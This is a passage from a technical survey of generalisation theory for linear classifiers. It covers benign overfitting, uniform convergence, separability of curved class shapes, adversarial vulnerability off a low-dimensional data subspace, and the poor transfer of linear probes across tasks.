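If the images lie exactly in the 20-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier almost certainly cannot fit the labels. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose which 100 labels to flip, but by Cover's count a linear classifier can produce only 2¹³³ labellings, so the chance of a perfect fit to randomly flipped labels is at most one in 2³³¹. Noise in every pixel makes the fit possible, but only with long weights. Suppose the leading directions alone give each image an output of +1 or −1 according to its true class. To fit a flipped label, the remaining directions (the tail) must change the output by 2. With a residual of η = 0.01, this takes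 tail weights of length 2√(100/0.01) = 200, and the margin bound on the test error is then about 12.6.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, more examples do not tighten the bound, because the required length grows like √n and cancels its √n factor. The margin-adapted dimension is about 385 at this margin and also grows nearly in proportion to n. No classifier can have an error below 10% on new examples with equally noisy labels, and the training error is zero, so a valid bound on the gap must be at least 0.1 and must be only slightly larger to be useful.

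### How the tail absorbs the noise

Bartlett and colleagues study regression, where the labels are real numbers yᵢ = θ·xᵢ plus independent noise of variance σ². They analyse the shortest w that fits every label exactly, which is also the w that gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

Split each point into its leading part z and its tail r, as before. If the tail is spread over many more than n directions, the tail parts of the n examples are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same squared length η. Their matrix of inner products is then close to η times the identity. Putting this into the formula w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y shows that the leading part v of w minimises

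Σ (v·zᵢ − yᵢ)² + η|v|².

So the leading weights are those of ridge regression in 20 dimensions, even though the fit has no explicit penalty. On the scale used earlier, where the penalty μ|w|² is added to the average squared error, μ is η/n = 0.00001. The leading directions have variances of about 0.05, so the penalty shrinks the weights by only 0.02%. Label noise in these directions therefore adds only about σ²k/n to the error, as in ordinary least squares.

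The tail has to fit whatever the leading part leaves over. Call these leftovers eᵢ, which are mostly noise. The tail weights are u = Σ eᵢrᵢ/η, and on a new point with tail r they add

u·r = Σ eᵢ(rᵢ·r)/η

to the prediction. The new tail is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so this sum is small. Each product rᵢ·r has variance Σλⱼ², summed over the tail directions, and η is Σλⱼ over the same directions. The variance of u·r is therefore about

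nσ² · Σλⱼ² / (Σλⱼ)² = σ²n/R,

where R = (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ² is the effective rank of the tail. It is the participation ratio from the last section, applied to the tail alone, so it is m for m equal directions and does not change if the whole tail becomes fainter or stronger.

The theorem needs a rule for where the tail begins. Let r_k be the variance beyond the first k directions divided by λ_{k+1}, the largest variance among them. Bartlett and colleagues define k* as the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. Beyond k*, no direction holds more than a 1/(bn) share of the remaining variance, and this keeps the tails of n examples nearly perpendicular. They prove that, up to constant factors, fitting the noise costs

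σ² · ( k*/n + n/R )

in expected squared error, with matching upper and lower bounds. If k* is not small compared with n, the cost is at least a constant fraction of σ². A separate term in the upper bound covers the distortion of the signal, and it is small when the total variance divided by λ₁ is small compared with n.

With constants dropped, k* = 10, n = 1,000 and 100,000 equal tail directions give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With 2,000 tail directions, the result is 0.01 + 0.5, or about 0.5. The approximation is already too low there, because the exact multiplier for equal directions, found by Njaradi and colleagues, is n/(m − n), which is 1 for m = 2,000. The running example, with k = 20 and 9,980 tail directions, gives 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12.

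A low-dimensional signal therefore helps a classifier that fits every training label exactly only if the tail is spread over many more directions than there are examples. The bound of Gottlieb and colleagues requires a small tail, but here the number of directions in the tail matters far more than its size.

### Which spectra have such a tail

The tail can have too little variance for overfitting to be benign, but only if that variance is extremely small. Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues that decay exponentially, with a little extra variance added equally to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p is much larger than n and the total added variance is much smaller than n but not exponentially small. A decaying direction counts as leading if its variance exceeds roughly the added total divided by n, so the number of leading directions, k*, grows only with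 the logarithm of the ratio of n to that total. With n = 1,000, cutting the total added variance from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the k*/n term of the bound from about 0.012 to 0.021, apart from constants.

Benign overfitting is rare when the spectrum has no flat floor. For the spectrum 1/i², the total variance beyond the first k directions is about 1/k and the next eigenvalue is about 1/k², so r_k is about k, and k* cannot be small compared with n. Bartlett and colleagues show that, among fixed spectra of the form 1/(i^α·lnᵝ(i + 1)) in infinitely many dimensions, benign overfitting occurs only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues is barely finite. They conclude that benign overfitting is more typical in high but finite dimension.

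This matters for real data because many measured spectra look more like a power law or a geometric decay than a few large eigenvalues followed by many small, equal ones. In the geometric spectrum used earlier as a stand-in for CIFAR-10, r_k never exceeds 223. So with 1,000 examples no k qualifies as k*, and interpolating noisy labels adds at least a constant fraction of the noise variance to the prediction error.

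### Classification is more forgiving

A classifier needs only the right sign, so it can tolerate output noise that would ruin a regression. Suppose the first coordinate is exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining variance is spread evenly over m tail directions. Suppose 10% of the n = 1,000 training labels are flipped, and w is the shortest weight vector that fits all the resulting labels exactly. If the total tail variance is well below 1,000, the weight on the first coordinate is about 0.8, the average product of label and true class. The tail weights must fit the remainder, which has size 0.2 at each correctly labelled example and 1.8 at each flipped one, with a mean square of 0.36. On a new point, the tail therefore adds noise with variance 0.36n/(m − n) to an output of ±0.8.

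| Tail directions m | Standard deviation of the tail's contribution | New points on the wrong side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | practically none |

The last column compares predictions with the true classes. With 2,000 tail directions, the interpolating classifier's squared error is 0.72, twice the best linear predictor's 0.36, but the classifier still predicts the true class for 91% of new points.

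Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, prove a general version. Their two classes are clusters centred at c and −c with the same covariance matrix Σ, and each training label is flipped with a small constant probability. They fit the labels by ridge regression, including the case of no penalty, in which the fit is exact. For Gaussian clusters, the error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

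(c·w) / √(wᵀΣw).

The best classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹c, which emphasise directions where the clusters are narrow. Tsigler and colleagues show that, without flipped labels, the ridge solution behaves like (Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹c plus a noise term. Here Λ is the explicit penalty plus the total variance of the tail, so the tail again acts as a built-in ridge penalty. The solution is close to the best weights in the leading directions and proportional to c in the tail.

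With flipped labels and well-separated clusters, the lower bound on the ratio no longer depends on c. With no explicit penalty, it becomes a constant divided by √(k/n + n/R), so the condition for a small error is the one Bartlett and colleagues found for regression. The matching upper bound on the ratio holds only for clean labels, so for noisy labels the theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient for a small error, but not that they are necessary.

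Unlike an interpolator in regression, which learns nothing about a signal that lies in the tail, a classifier in the cluster model can reach arbitrarily high accuracy even when the classes differ only in the tail, because c is part of every data point. The signal then does not need to be low-dimensional.

In the formula, an explicit penalty increases Λ, which appears squared in the denominator of the noise term. For data without a flat tail, the penalty can therefore have much the same effect as extra tail variance, but the classifier no longer fits every training label. On clean labels, Tsigler and colleagues find no significant gain from raising the penalty once the tail has a high effective rank.

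### Maximum-margin classifiers with flipped labels

Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, not the least-squares solution. This separator has no closed formula, but it is easy to describe because the tails are nearly perpendicular to one another.

The separator is the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Suppose the leading weights are v. At example i they fall short by sᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·zᵢ)), and the tail weights must supply the difference. With perpendicular tails, the cheapest way to do so adds sᵢ²/|rᵢ|² to the squared length of w. The separator therefore minimises

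|v|² + Σ sᵢ²/|rᵢ|².

This is the usual objective for a classifier that tolerates errors, a squared hinge loss plus a penalty on |v|². So a classifier that must fit every training label in 10,000 dimensions behaves like an error-tolerant classifier in 20 dimensions.

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, proves the limiting form of this statement. He allows any distribution on k fixed coordinates, adds a high-dimensional tail, and lets n and d grow, with d growing sufficiently faster than n. The first k coordinates of the separator then minimise the expected squared hinge loss, weighted by 1/|r|², and the rest of w has no effect on predictions. Overfitting is therefore benign if and only if minimising that loss also gives few classification errors. Shamir shows that if a hyperplane in the k coordinates separates the true classes, some positive rate of flipped labels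 is harmless for almost any distribution. For mixtures of symmetric distributions and similar cases, any non-trivial rate is harmless.

An example with half the tail length counts four times as much. In regression, this weighting generally biases the interpolating solution away from the best linear predictor, unless the labels follow a linear rule plus noise. Shamir therefore regards benign overfitting as more brittle in regression than in classification.

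*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when whole data points, and not just their tails, are nearly perpendicular, the separator is close to w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which gives every example about the same weight. The output at a training point contains the term yᵢ|xᵢ|², which is larger than the contributions of all the other examples together, so the classifier reproduces that example's own label even if it is wrong. A new point has no such term, so its predicted label depends on the combined contributions of all the examples, in which 900 correctly labelled examples outweigh 100 wrongly labelled ones.

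This result assumes that, for points of equal length, |x|² is at least pn times the largest inner product between two examples, for some p ≥ 3. At p = 3, the largest weight is at most three times the smallest, and at p = 100 it is at most 1.02 times the smallest. For 1,000 points spread evenly over all directions, meeting the condition with p = 3 takes roughly 200 million dimensions. The table above shows good predictions with 10,000 dimensions, so the condition is far from necessary for good prediction.

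The two-cluster example is outside this regime because all points of a class share a large first coordinate. With enough tail directions, its least-squares interpolator is also the maximum-margin separator, but the wrongly labelled examples have nine times the weight of the correct ones (1.8 against 0.2). Fitting a wrong label requires much more weight on that example when the classes are far apart, which makes strong signals harder to analyse once labels are noisy. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) report in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that earlier proofs for flipped labels covered only weak signals and nearly equal variances. If every direction has variance 1, a signal is weak when |c|² is far below d/n. For 10,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, |c| must be well below 3.2.

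Hashimoto and colleagues extend the proofs to stronger signals. Their bound on the test error for noisy labels changes form as the signal grows, and for intermediate and strong signals it behaves differently from the bound for clean labels. They also drop the assumptions that the noise has Gaussian-like tails and that all points have similar lengths, but still require the noise parts to be nearly perpendicular to one another. For unequal variances, they replace the dimension with the total variance divided by the square root of Σλᵢ², which is the square root of R for the whole spectrum. The weaker assumptions lead to a stricter condition on the dimension. If the noise coordinates have equal variance and only bounded fourth moments, their sufficient condition requires d to be of order n², or about a million dimensions for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants.

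An interpolating classifier also needs separable data, which sets a minimum dimension. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) studies the limit in which the number of features p and the number of examples n grow in proportion. When the features determine only the probability of each label, the data become separable once p/n exceeds some constant. Separability alone does not make the overfitting harmless. In regression, the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues shows that near-optimal interpolation requires R to be much larger than n. R never exceeds the number of directions, so there must be many more dimensions than examples. Tsigler and colleagues think that classification needs a similar structure, but they have not proved it.

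Montanari and colleagues also prove that the separability threshold and the test error depend only on the covariance of the features and their covariance with the labels. Calculations for Gaussian data therefore also apply to some non-Gaussian data. One such case is the output of a layer of random neurons applied to Gaussian inputs. The equivalent Gaussian features are a linear function of the input plus independent noise of equal variance in every feature. The nonlinearity therefore produces a flat tail, even if the layer has far more neurons than the inputs have dimensions. The result covers this random layer and features with independent entries, but it does not directly apply to trained networks.

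### Can a bound on a whole class explain this?

Most of the bounds in earlier sections hold for every classifier in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can fail even when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces. Their simplest example uses a linear classifier and has no wrong labels.

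Each point has a few signal coordinates, which together form the vector 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the noise part has a squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero weights and makes one pass of gradient steps. This gives the signal weights 2nu and the noise weights Σ yᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the noise part of example i. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the classifier's outputs are as follows.

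- On a new point, the signal contributes 4 in the right direction and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the test error is about 0.004%.
- On a training point, the example's own noise part adds another 32, so the output is about 36 with the right sign.

If we reverse the noise part of every training point and keep the signal and the label, the trained classifier's outputs in the direction of the true label are about 4 − 32 = −28, so it mislabels all 1,000 points. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of samples. If it excludes a quarter, it must still hold for both the original and reversed versions of at least half of all samples. For most of these, the classifier trained on the original has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversed sample. The bound must be at least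 as large as this gap, so it cannot be below about 1.

Choosing a smaller class of classifiers does not help, because the argument already uses only classifiers that training returns and that predict well. Nagarajan and Kolter note that the argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the training error from above as well as the test error, but not to purely one-sided ones. They know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. The result also does not rule out that two-sided bounds work for training with an explicit penalty.

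Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the negative result and prove a similar one for interpolation in regression. For any family of samples with probability above 2/3, the expected worst gap among the resulting interpolators does not settle below 1.5σ², even if the true gap tends to σ². Changing the sign of the noise in every label again shows the difficulty. The old interpolator misses each new label by twice the noise, so its average squared error on the new labels is 4σ², while its test error is near σ².

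They then apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, called a surrogate. In regression it is the shortest w that fits the training labels with their noise removed. The gap of the real interpolator splits into three amounts:

- the surrogate's error on the noisy training labels, which is the average squared noise, or about σ²;
- the extra test error from fitting the noise, which is the k*/n + n/R cost again;
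- the surrogate's own gap between training and test error, which uniform convergence does control.

For an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they build the surrogate by redrawing part of the randomness in the training data. They first claimed the regression result under slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett and colleagues, but adopted the same conditions after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. The surrogate is a tool for proofs, since a researcher with noisy labels cannot compute it.

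Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, object that this account does not identify a short w as the reason for good predictions and does not cover other short interpolators. They keep uniform convergence but apply it only to weight vectors that fit the sample exactly. Reversed samples then cause no difficulty, because the old w does not fit them and so does not belong to the class. For Gaussian data they prove that, with high probability, every exact fit of length at most B has an expected squared error of at most about

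B²η/n,

where η is the total variance of the tail and the number of leading directions is small compared with n. They also show that the shortest exact fit has a length of at most about |w*| + σ√(n/η), where w* is the true weight vector. Substituting this for B gives

( σ + |w*|√(η/n) )².

The growth of the weights made the margin bound at the start of this section useless, but here it produces exactly the unavoidable error σ². With σ² = 0.36, |w*| = 10, η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.40. The error reaches σ² in the limit under almost the same conditions that Bartlett and colleagues require: few leading directions compared with n, a small |w*|√(η/n), and a tail whose effective rank is much larger than n. The bound also covers training that does not find the shortest exact fit. For example, an exact fit whose weight vector is 10% longer than the shortest has an error of at most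 about 1.21σ².

The factor in front of B²η/n has to be 1, because a larger factor would guarantee only some multiple of σ². Koehler and colleagues note that earlier work gives a bound of the same form for general data, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Their own correction factors shrink slowly as n grows. One can be as large as 66√(k/n), and the theorem requires it to be below 1, so for k = 20 the theorem guarantees the result only with more than 87,000 examples.

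Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows why classification needs the same precision. With only its noise weights, their trained classifier still labels every training point correctly, with outputs of about 32, but it does no better than chance on new points. This noise-only w has length 179, while the full w has length 190 and outputs of 36. Scaled up to outputs of 36, the noise-only w would have length 201, only 6% more than the full w. A bound based on length has to separate the two, and a bound that is loose by a factor of two cannot do so. Koehler and colleagues prove a sufficiently sharp bound for regression on Gaussian data. They see no reason why it should not hold much more widely, but leave the extension open.

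## Where does a low dimension not help?

If no classifier in a class fits the training labels well, a bound on the generalisation gap only guarantees that the test error will be about as high as the training error.

### Classes that differ along a low-variance direction

Suppose the images vary along 21 perpendicular directions. Twenty of them share 99% of the variance equally and are unrelated to the label. The last holds 1%, and along it every image of one class has the coordinate +0.1 and every image of the other has −0.1. PCA with k = 20 discards the last direction, so the projected classes coincide, as in the four-point example of Mohri and colleagues, and every classifier trained on the projected images has a test error of 50%. Least squares on 1,000 examples would reach a training error of about 44% by fitting chance patterns. The gap between training and test error would then be only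 about six percentage points, even though the classifier does no better than guessing.

The problem is that the subspace was chosen without using the labels. On all 10,000 coordinates, the data lie in 21 dimensions and are linearly separable, so the leave-one-out bound gives the maximum-margin separator an expected error of at most 2.1%. A penalty on |w|² also favours high-variance directions, but it never removes any of the 21 entirely. Even with an extremely strong penalty, which makes the solution a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the error here is only about 8%.

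Features of real networks often carry useful information in a small share of their variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew cartoon scenes from known numbers, 12 of which set the positions of people and animals. They passed the scenes through DINOv3, a pretrained image network, and trained linear probes on its 768 output features. The probes explained 88% of the variance of these 12 numbers on average, but the 12 numbers together explained only 18% of the variance of the features, or about 1.5% each. In larger DINOv3 models, the probes recovered the positions better, and the positions explained a smaller share of the feature variance.

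PCA would have done little harm in this case, because the first 17 principal components contained 90% of the variance related to position. Wang and Zhang similarly found that, for photographs, nearly all the class signal lay in the first 40 components. Both results are specific to particular networks, and no theorem about dimension implies them.

### The No Free Lunch argument

Ebtekar and colleagues make the general point with a counting argument. Suppose each input in a finite set has a label of +1 or −1, and a learner sees some of the labels. Exactly half of the labellings that agree with those labels give +1 to any particular input whose label is hidden. A learner that treats all labellings as equally plausible therefore does no better than guessing on the hidden labels, however many examples it has seen. To do better, it must favour some labellings in advance.

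Restricting the learner to a small class of functions is one way to limit overfitting, but many classes are equally small. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x. In arithmetic modulo 19, the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits these three points, but it sends 0 to 9. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions, and so do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Theorems that depend only on the size of a class give both the same guarantee against overfitting. If the true function is f(x) = x, the class of lines fits it and the class of cubics underfits most samples, while the reverse holds if the true function is the cubic above.

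A low dimension makes a good fit to the training data more informative about test error, but it also makes a good fit impossible for almost every labelling. For 1,000 points in a 20-dimensional subspace, halfspaces can produce about 2¹³³ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. At most 2⁵⁹⁸ labellings differ from one of these on 100 points or fewer, so for all but one in 2⁴⁰² labellings, every halfspace has a training error above 10%.

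Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success cannot fully justify the choice of class. If each earlier learning problem is treated as one example, then predicting the next problem is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. They propose favouring rules that a short program can compute from the information already available. In practice, a researcher using a linear classifier can at least check from the training error whether the class suits the labels.

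### Entangled classes

Two interleaved spirals in a plane have a manifold dimension of 1 and lie in a subspace of dimension 2, so a linear classifier's training and test errors are very close after 1,000 examples. Both errors are high because the spirals wind around each other and no line comes close to separating them. With more examples, the estimate of the error becomes more precise, but the error stays high.

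Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, used such spirals to compare the effect of this difficulty with that of dimension. They define the entanglement of two classes as the number of connected flat pieces needed to build a boundary between them. They ranked real data sets by entanglement using the accuracy of a linear support vector machine, which is lower when the classes are more entangled. For the spirals, they varied the winding angle from 1 to 2, the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 11 and the ambient dimension from 2 to 12, and counted how many examples a neural network needed to reach a fixed test accuracy.

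In a linear regression on 605 such settings, going from the loosest to the tightest spiral raised the number of examples needed by about 168, and going from 1 to 11 intrinsic dimensions raised it by about 100. The ambient dimension had no significant effect. An extra intrinsic dimension added almost no examples for the loosest spirals but about 33 for the tightest.

Kienitz and colleagues found a similar pattern when classifying cats against dogs in CIFAR-10 and the digits 8 and 9 in a set of house numbers. They lowered the entanglement by replacing images near the class boundary with noisy copies from the interior, and raised the intrinsic dimension by adding up to 150 dimensions of noise. Once they had replaced enough boundary images, the extra dimensions made no significant difference. This test isolates the effect of entanglement less well than the spiral test, because replacing images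 changes more than the shape of the boundary.

They also noticed that four common image sets rank in the same order by entanglement as by the intrinsic dimensions Pope and colleagues had estimated. The link Pope and colleagues saw between dimension and error on real images may therefore be partly due to entanglement. The networks in these experiments could learn curved boundaries, so entanglement only raised the number of examples they needed, but it sets a minimum error for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat.

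### When a hyperplane can separate curved shapes

A hyperplane separates two shapes exactly when it separates their convex hulls, the smallest convex sets that contain them. If one class lies on a circle and the other at its centre, no line separates them, because the convex hull of the circle is the whole disc, which contains the centre.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, calculate how many shapes a hyperplane can typically separate. Each shape represents one object seen under many conditions, such as a dog at every angle and distance, and extends in D directions. The P shapes lie in N dimensions and have random labels, and the hyperplane must put the whole of each shape on its correct side.

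Cover's count gives the answer at two extremes. If the shapes shrink to points, a hyperplane can typically separate up to 2N of them. If they grow until each fills an entire D-dimensional flat, w must be perpendicular to every direction in which any shape extends. That uses up PD dimensions, and the shapes then behave like P points in the remaining N − PD. Separation is typically possible up to P = 2(N − PD), which gives

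P = 2N/(1 + 2D).

For shapes of finite size in 10,000 dimensions with D = 20, the limit lies between 488 and 20,000 objects. If all the shapes lie in one 20-dimensional subspace and each extends in five directions, the limit lies roughly between 4 and 40. Confining the data to fewer dimensions thus improves the bound on the gap but reduces the number of objects that a linear classifier can separate under arbitrary labels.

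A shape's radius and dimension D determine whether it behaves more like a point or a flat. Chung and colleagues calculate with the replica method that its behaviour changes from one to the other at a radius of order 1/√D, measured in units of the shape's distance from the origin. For irregular shapes, they define an effective radius and dimension from the points that constrain the separating hyperplane. A ball with that radius and dimension has nearly the same capacity as the shape.

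Adding coordinates that are linear functions of the existing ones does not make classes easier to separate with a hyperplane. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, count the fewest examples of other classes that a halfspace must contain if it contains every example of one class. They prove that this number stays the same when an affine map embeds the data in a larger space without merging any points. A nonlinear map can lower it. For the circle and its centre, adding the squared distance from the centre as a third coordinate makes the classes linearly separable.

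### When more dimensions help

Even without a nonlinear step, data that spread over more directions can be easier to classify. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning*, consider two classes spread uniformly over d-dimensional balls of radius 1 whose centres are a distance ε apart. The best classifier is the hyperplane halfway between the centres. It is perfect in any dimension when ε is 2 or more, because the balls don't overlap. When they do overlap, its accuracy depends strongly on d.

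When a point is drawn from a d-dimensional ball, its coordinate along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 2), because its squared coordinates can't sum to more than the squared radius. In 10,000 dimensions, a point almost never lies more than 0.05 from the centre along the line joining the two classes. The table uses ε = 0.2, and its last column is for the rule w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, with the origin midway between the centres.

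| Dimension d | Error of the best hyperplane | Error of w = Σ yᵢxᵢ after 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 32% | 37% |
| 100 | 16% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | practically none | practically none |

In 10,000 dimensions, halfspaces can label these 100 examples in every possible way, so the dimension bound gives no guarantee, but the simple rule still rarely makes mistakes. The bound depends on how many classifiers a learner must rule out, while the results in the table depend on how far apart the classes are compared with their spread along the line between them.

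Extra dimensions help here only because the total variance stays fixed. If each new direction adds noise of variance 1, as with the two Gaussian clusters used earlier to test the margin-adapted dimension, the same rule needs more examples as d grows. Even in 10,000 dimensions, the best hyperplane has an error of about 46% when ε = 0.002. Sutton and colleagues conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for separability.

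They then redefine intrinsic dimension to measure separability directly. Draw two points x and y at random and place a hyperplane through y, perpendicular to the line from a chosen centre c to y. The distribution has intrinsic dimension n if x falls on the far side of the hyperplane from c with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A uniform ball in d dimensions has n = d, so in 20 dimensions the probability is about one in two million. A higher n therefore means that points are easier to separate, whereas a high k weakens the bounds in earlier sections, so conclusions about one definition do not carry over to the other.

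Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, found a related benefit in image features. They took 1,000 kinds of object that a ResNet-50 network had not seen in training and distinguished between pairs of them using the network's 2,048 final features. Their linear classifier averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. It was right 98.6% of the time with five examples per class and 92.0% with one. The same rule applied to raw pixels averaged 66%.

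Their theory predicts that the error on class a is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

½ · [ S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √( 1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a ).

S is the squared distance between the class centres divided by the squared radius of class a. R_a and R_b are the radii of the two classes. D is the participation ratio of the variation within class a. O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. The predictions agreed closely with the measured errors.

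D appears only in the term 1/(D·m). If the classes don't vary along the line between their centres, one example in 50 dimensions is as good as five examples in 10. This is because a new image is compared with only a few training images, and its distances to them vary a lot by chance in low dimensions but stay close to their typical value in high dimensions. Averaging over more examples removes the same noise, so the advantage of high dimension disappears as m grows. The remaining term, O_a, also tends to fall as the variation spreads over more directions, as it does for the two balls.

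High-dimensional classes are better for learning a new object from a handful of examples, although Sorscher and colleagues cite the work on separating shapes as evidence that low-dimensional ones are better for sorting many familiar objects. The participation ratio D is about 35 in the trained network and about 12 in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Even 35, among 2,048 features, would count as low-dimensional in most of the arguments above.

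### Inputs that leave the subspace

All the guarantees apply to new examples drawn from the training distribution. If the mix of images changes but no kind of image becomes more than five times as common, the error can rise at most fivefold, for example from 2% to 10%. There is no such limit if images appear that the training distribution could never produce.

If the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace T, the weights perpendicular to T don't affect the output on any training or test image, so the bounds hold whatever those weights are. However, these weights can make the classifier sensitive to small changes that move an image out of T. If pixels have a typical size of 1, an image of 10,000 pixels has a length of about 100. Suppose a trained classifier gives an image the output 5 and its weights inside T have length 0.5. Flipping the label then takes a change of length 10 within T. If training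 started from random weights with variance 1/10,000 each, the part perpendicular to T still has length about 1, so a perpendicular change of length 5, or about 0.05 per pixel, is enough to flip the label. If the perpendicular weights had length 1,000, a change of length 0.005 would be enough, with exactly the same training and test errors.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent leaves the perpendicular part of each neuron's weights at its random starting value. A small perpendicular change to the input then flips the network's answer, and the same direction works for many inputs. If enough neurons respond to the input, the length of this change is at most on the order of the network's output times √(d/(d − k)).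 The proof requires d − k to be much larger than the number of neurons, so it allows only about 20 neurons in the running example.

Starting from smaller weights makes the classifier harder to fool, and so does a penalty on their squared length. In the linear example, starting weights ten times smaller would raise the length of the change needed to alter the classification from 5 to 50. If the weights were zero in every perpendicular direction, the classifier would ignore such changes. This would protect it against tampering in those directions, but it also could not use a new feature that distinguishes the classes if that feature never varied in the training data.

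Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover starting weights are not the main cause of this vulnerability. With enough training, the other weights keep growing and the leftover part becomes negligible by comparison. In their model, each cluster of data has its own small random shift in all the ambient directions. The network learns to use these shifts as if they were evidence about the label, so the weights in directions off the low-dimensional data come from training and do not fade. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and a weight penalty improved robustness only slightly.

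They prove that a network trained to convergence on such data labels new examples from the same clusters correctly with high probability, whatever the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions. As that gap grows, however, an attacker can fool the network by changing each coordinate by an amount that shrinks towards zero. The amount needed does not shrink towards zero if the changes must stay within the low-dimensional space where the data lie.

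Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds coordinates without adding information. The wider the border, the smaller the change needed to fool the network, until the effect levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed and accuracy was about 99% throughout, but the networks at higher resolution were easier to fool with a fixed change per pixel. This is partly because an image 320 pixels wide has 25 times as many coordinates as one 64 pixels wide, so the same change per pixel has five times the length. The border experiment is stronger evidence because the length of the change needed to fool the network fell.

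### Linear probes on unfamiliar data

Inputs can fall outside the training distribution without anyone tampering with them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a question was correct. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven question sets, on subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Each probe worked on the kind of question it was trained on, but most lost much of their accuracy on the others. Probes transferred fairly well between similar sets of factual questions.

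Most pairs of probes had weight vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5, or an angle of more than 60 degrees. This is weaker than the "orthogonal" in the title, but pairs with a higher similarity did transfer better. The activations for different kinds of question formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters. When Azizian and colleagues restricted the probe for one task to combinations of the other six probes, it performed worse than a probe trained freely on that task.

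*Do Hidden States Know More* reports a similar finding from five smaller models and three tests.

Across those models, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports cosine similarities of at most 0.31 between the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on science reasoning, school biology and common misconceptions, with most pairs below 0.17. Applying the direction from the reasoning test to another test could give worse results than relying on the model's own answer probabilities.

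A single hyperplane could serve all the tasks even if the weight vectors of separately trained probes have low similarity. A probe with a penalty on |w|² keeps its weights in the span of its own training data. If two kinds of question vary along different directions, their probes will be nearly perpendicular, and neither will have had examples to set its weights along the other's directions. Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all seven sets together came only slightly short of the seven specialised probes, and that adding the seven weight vectors worked about as well. These results fit the view that probes fail to transfer largely because their training examples did not cover the other tasks' directions.

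Transfer is partial when the directions partly overlap. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their cartoon scenes in two visual styles with the same layout and trained probes on one style at a time. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 on new scenes in the same style and 0.65 in the other style, even after they centred each style's features separately. The scale of the predictions was also badly wrong in the new style. After they rescaled the outputs using half of the new scenes, the probes explained 16% of the variance in position when transferred one way between the styles and 31% the other way.
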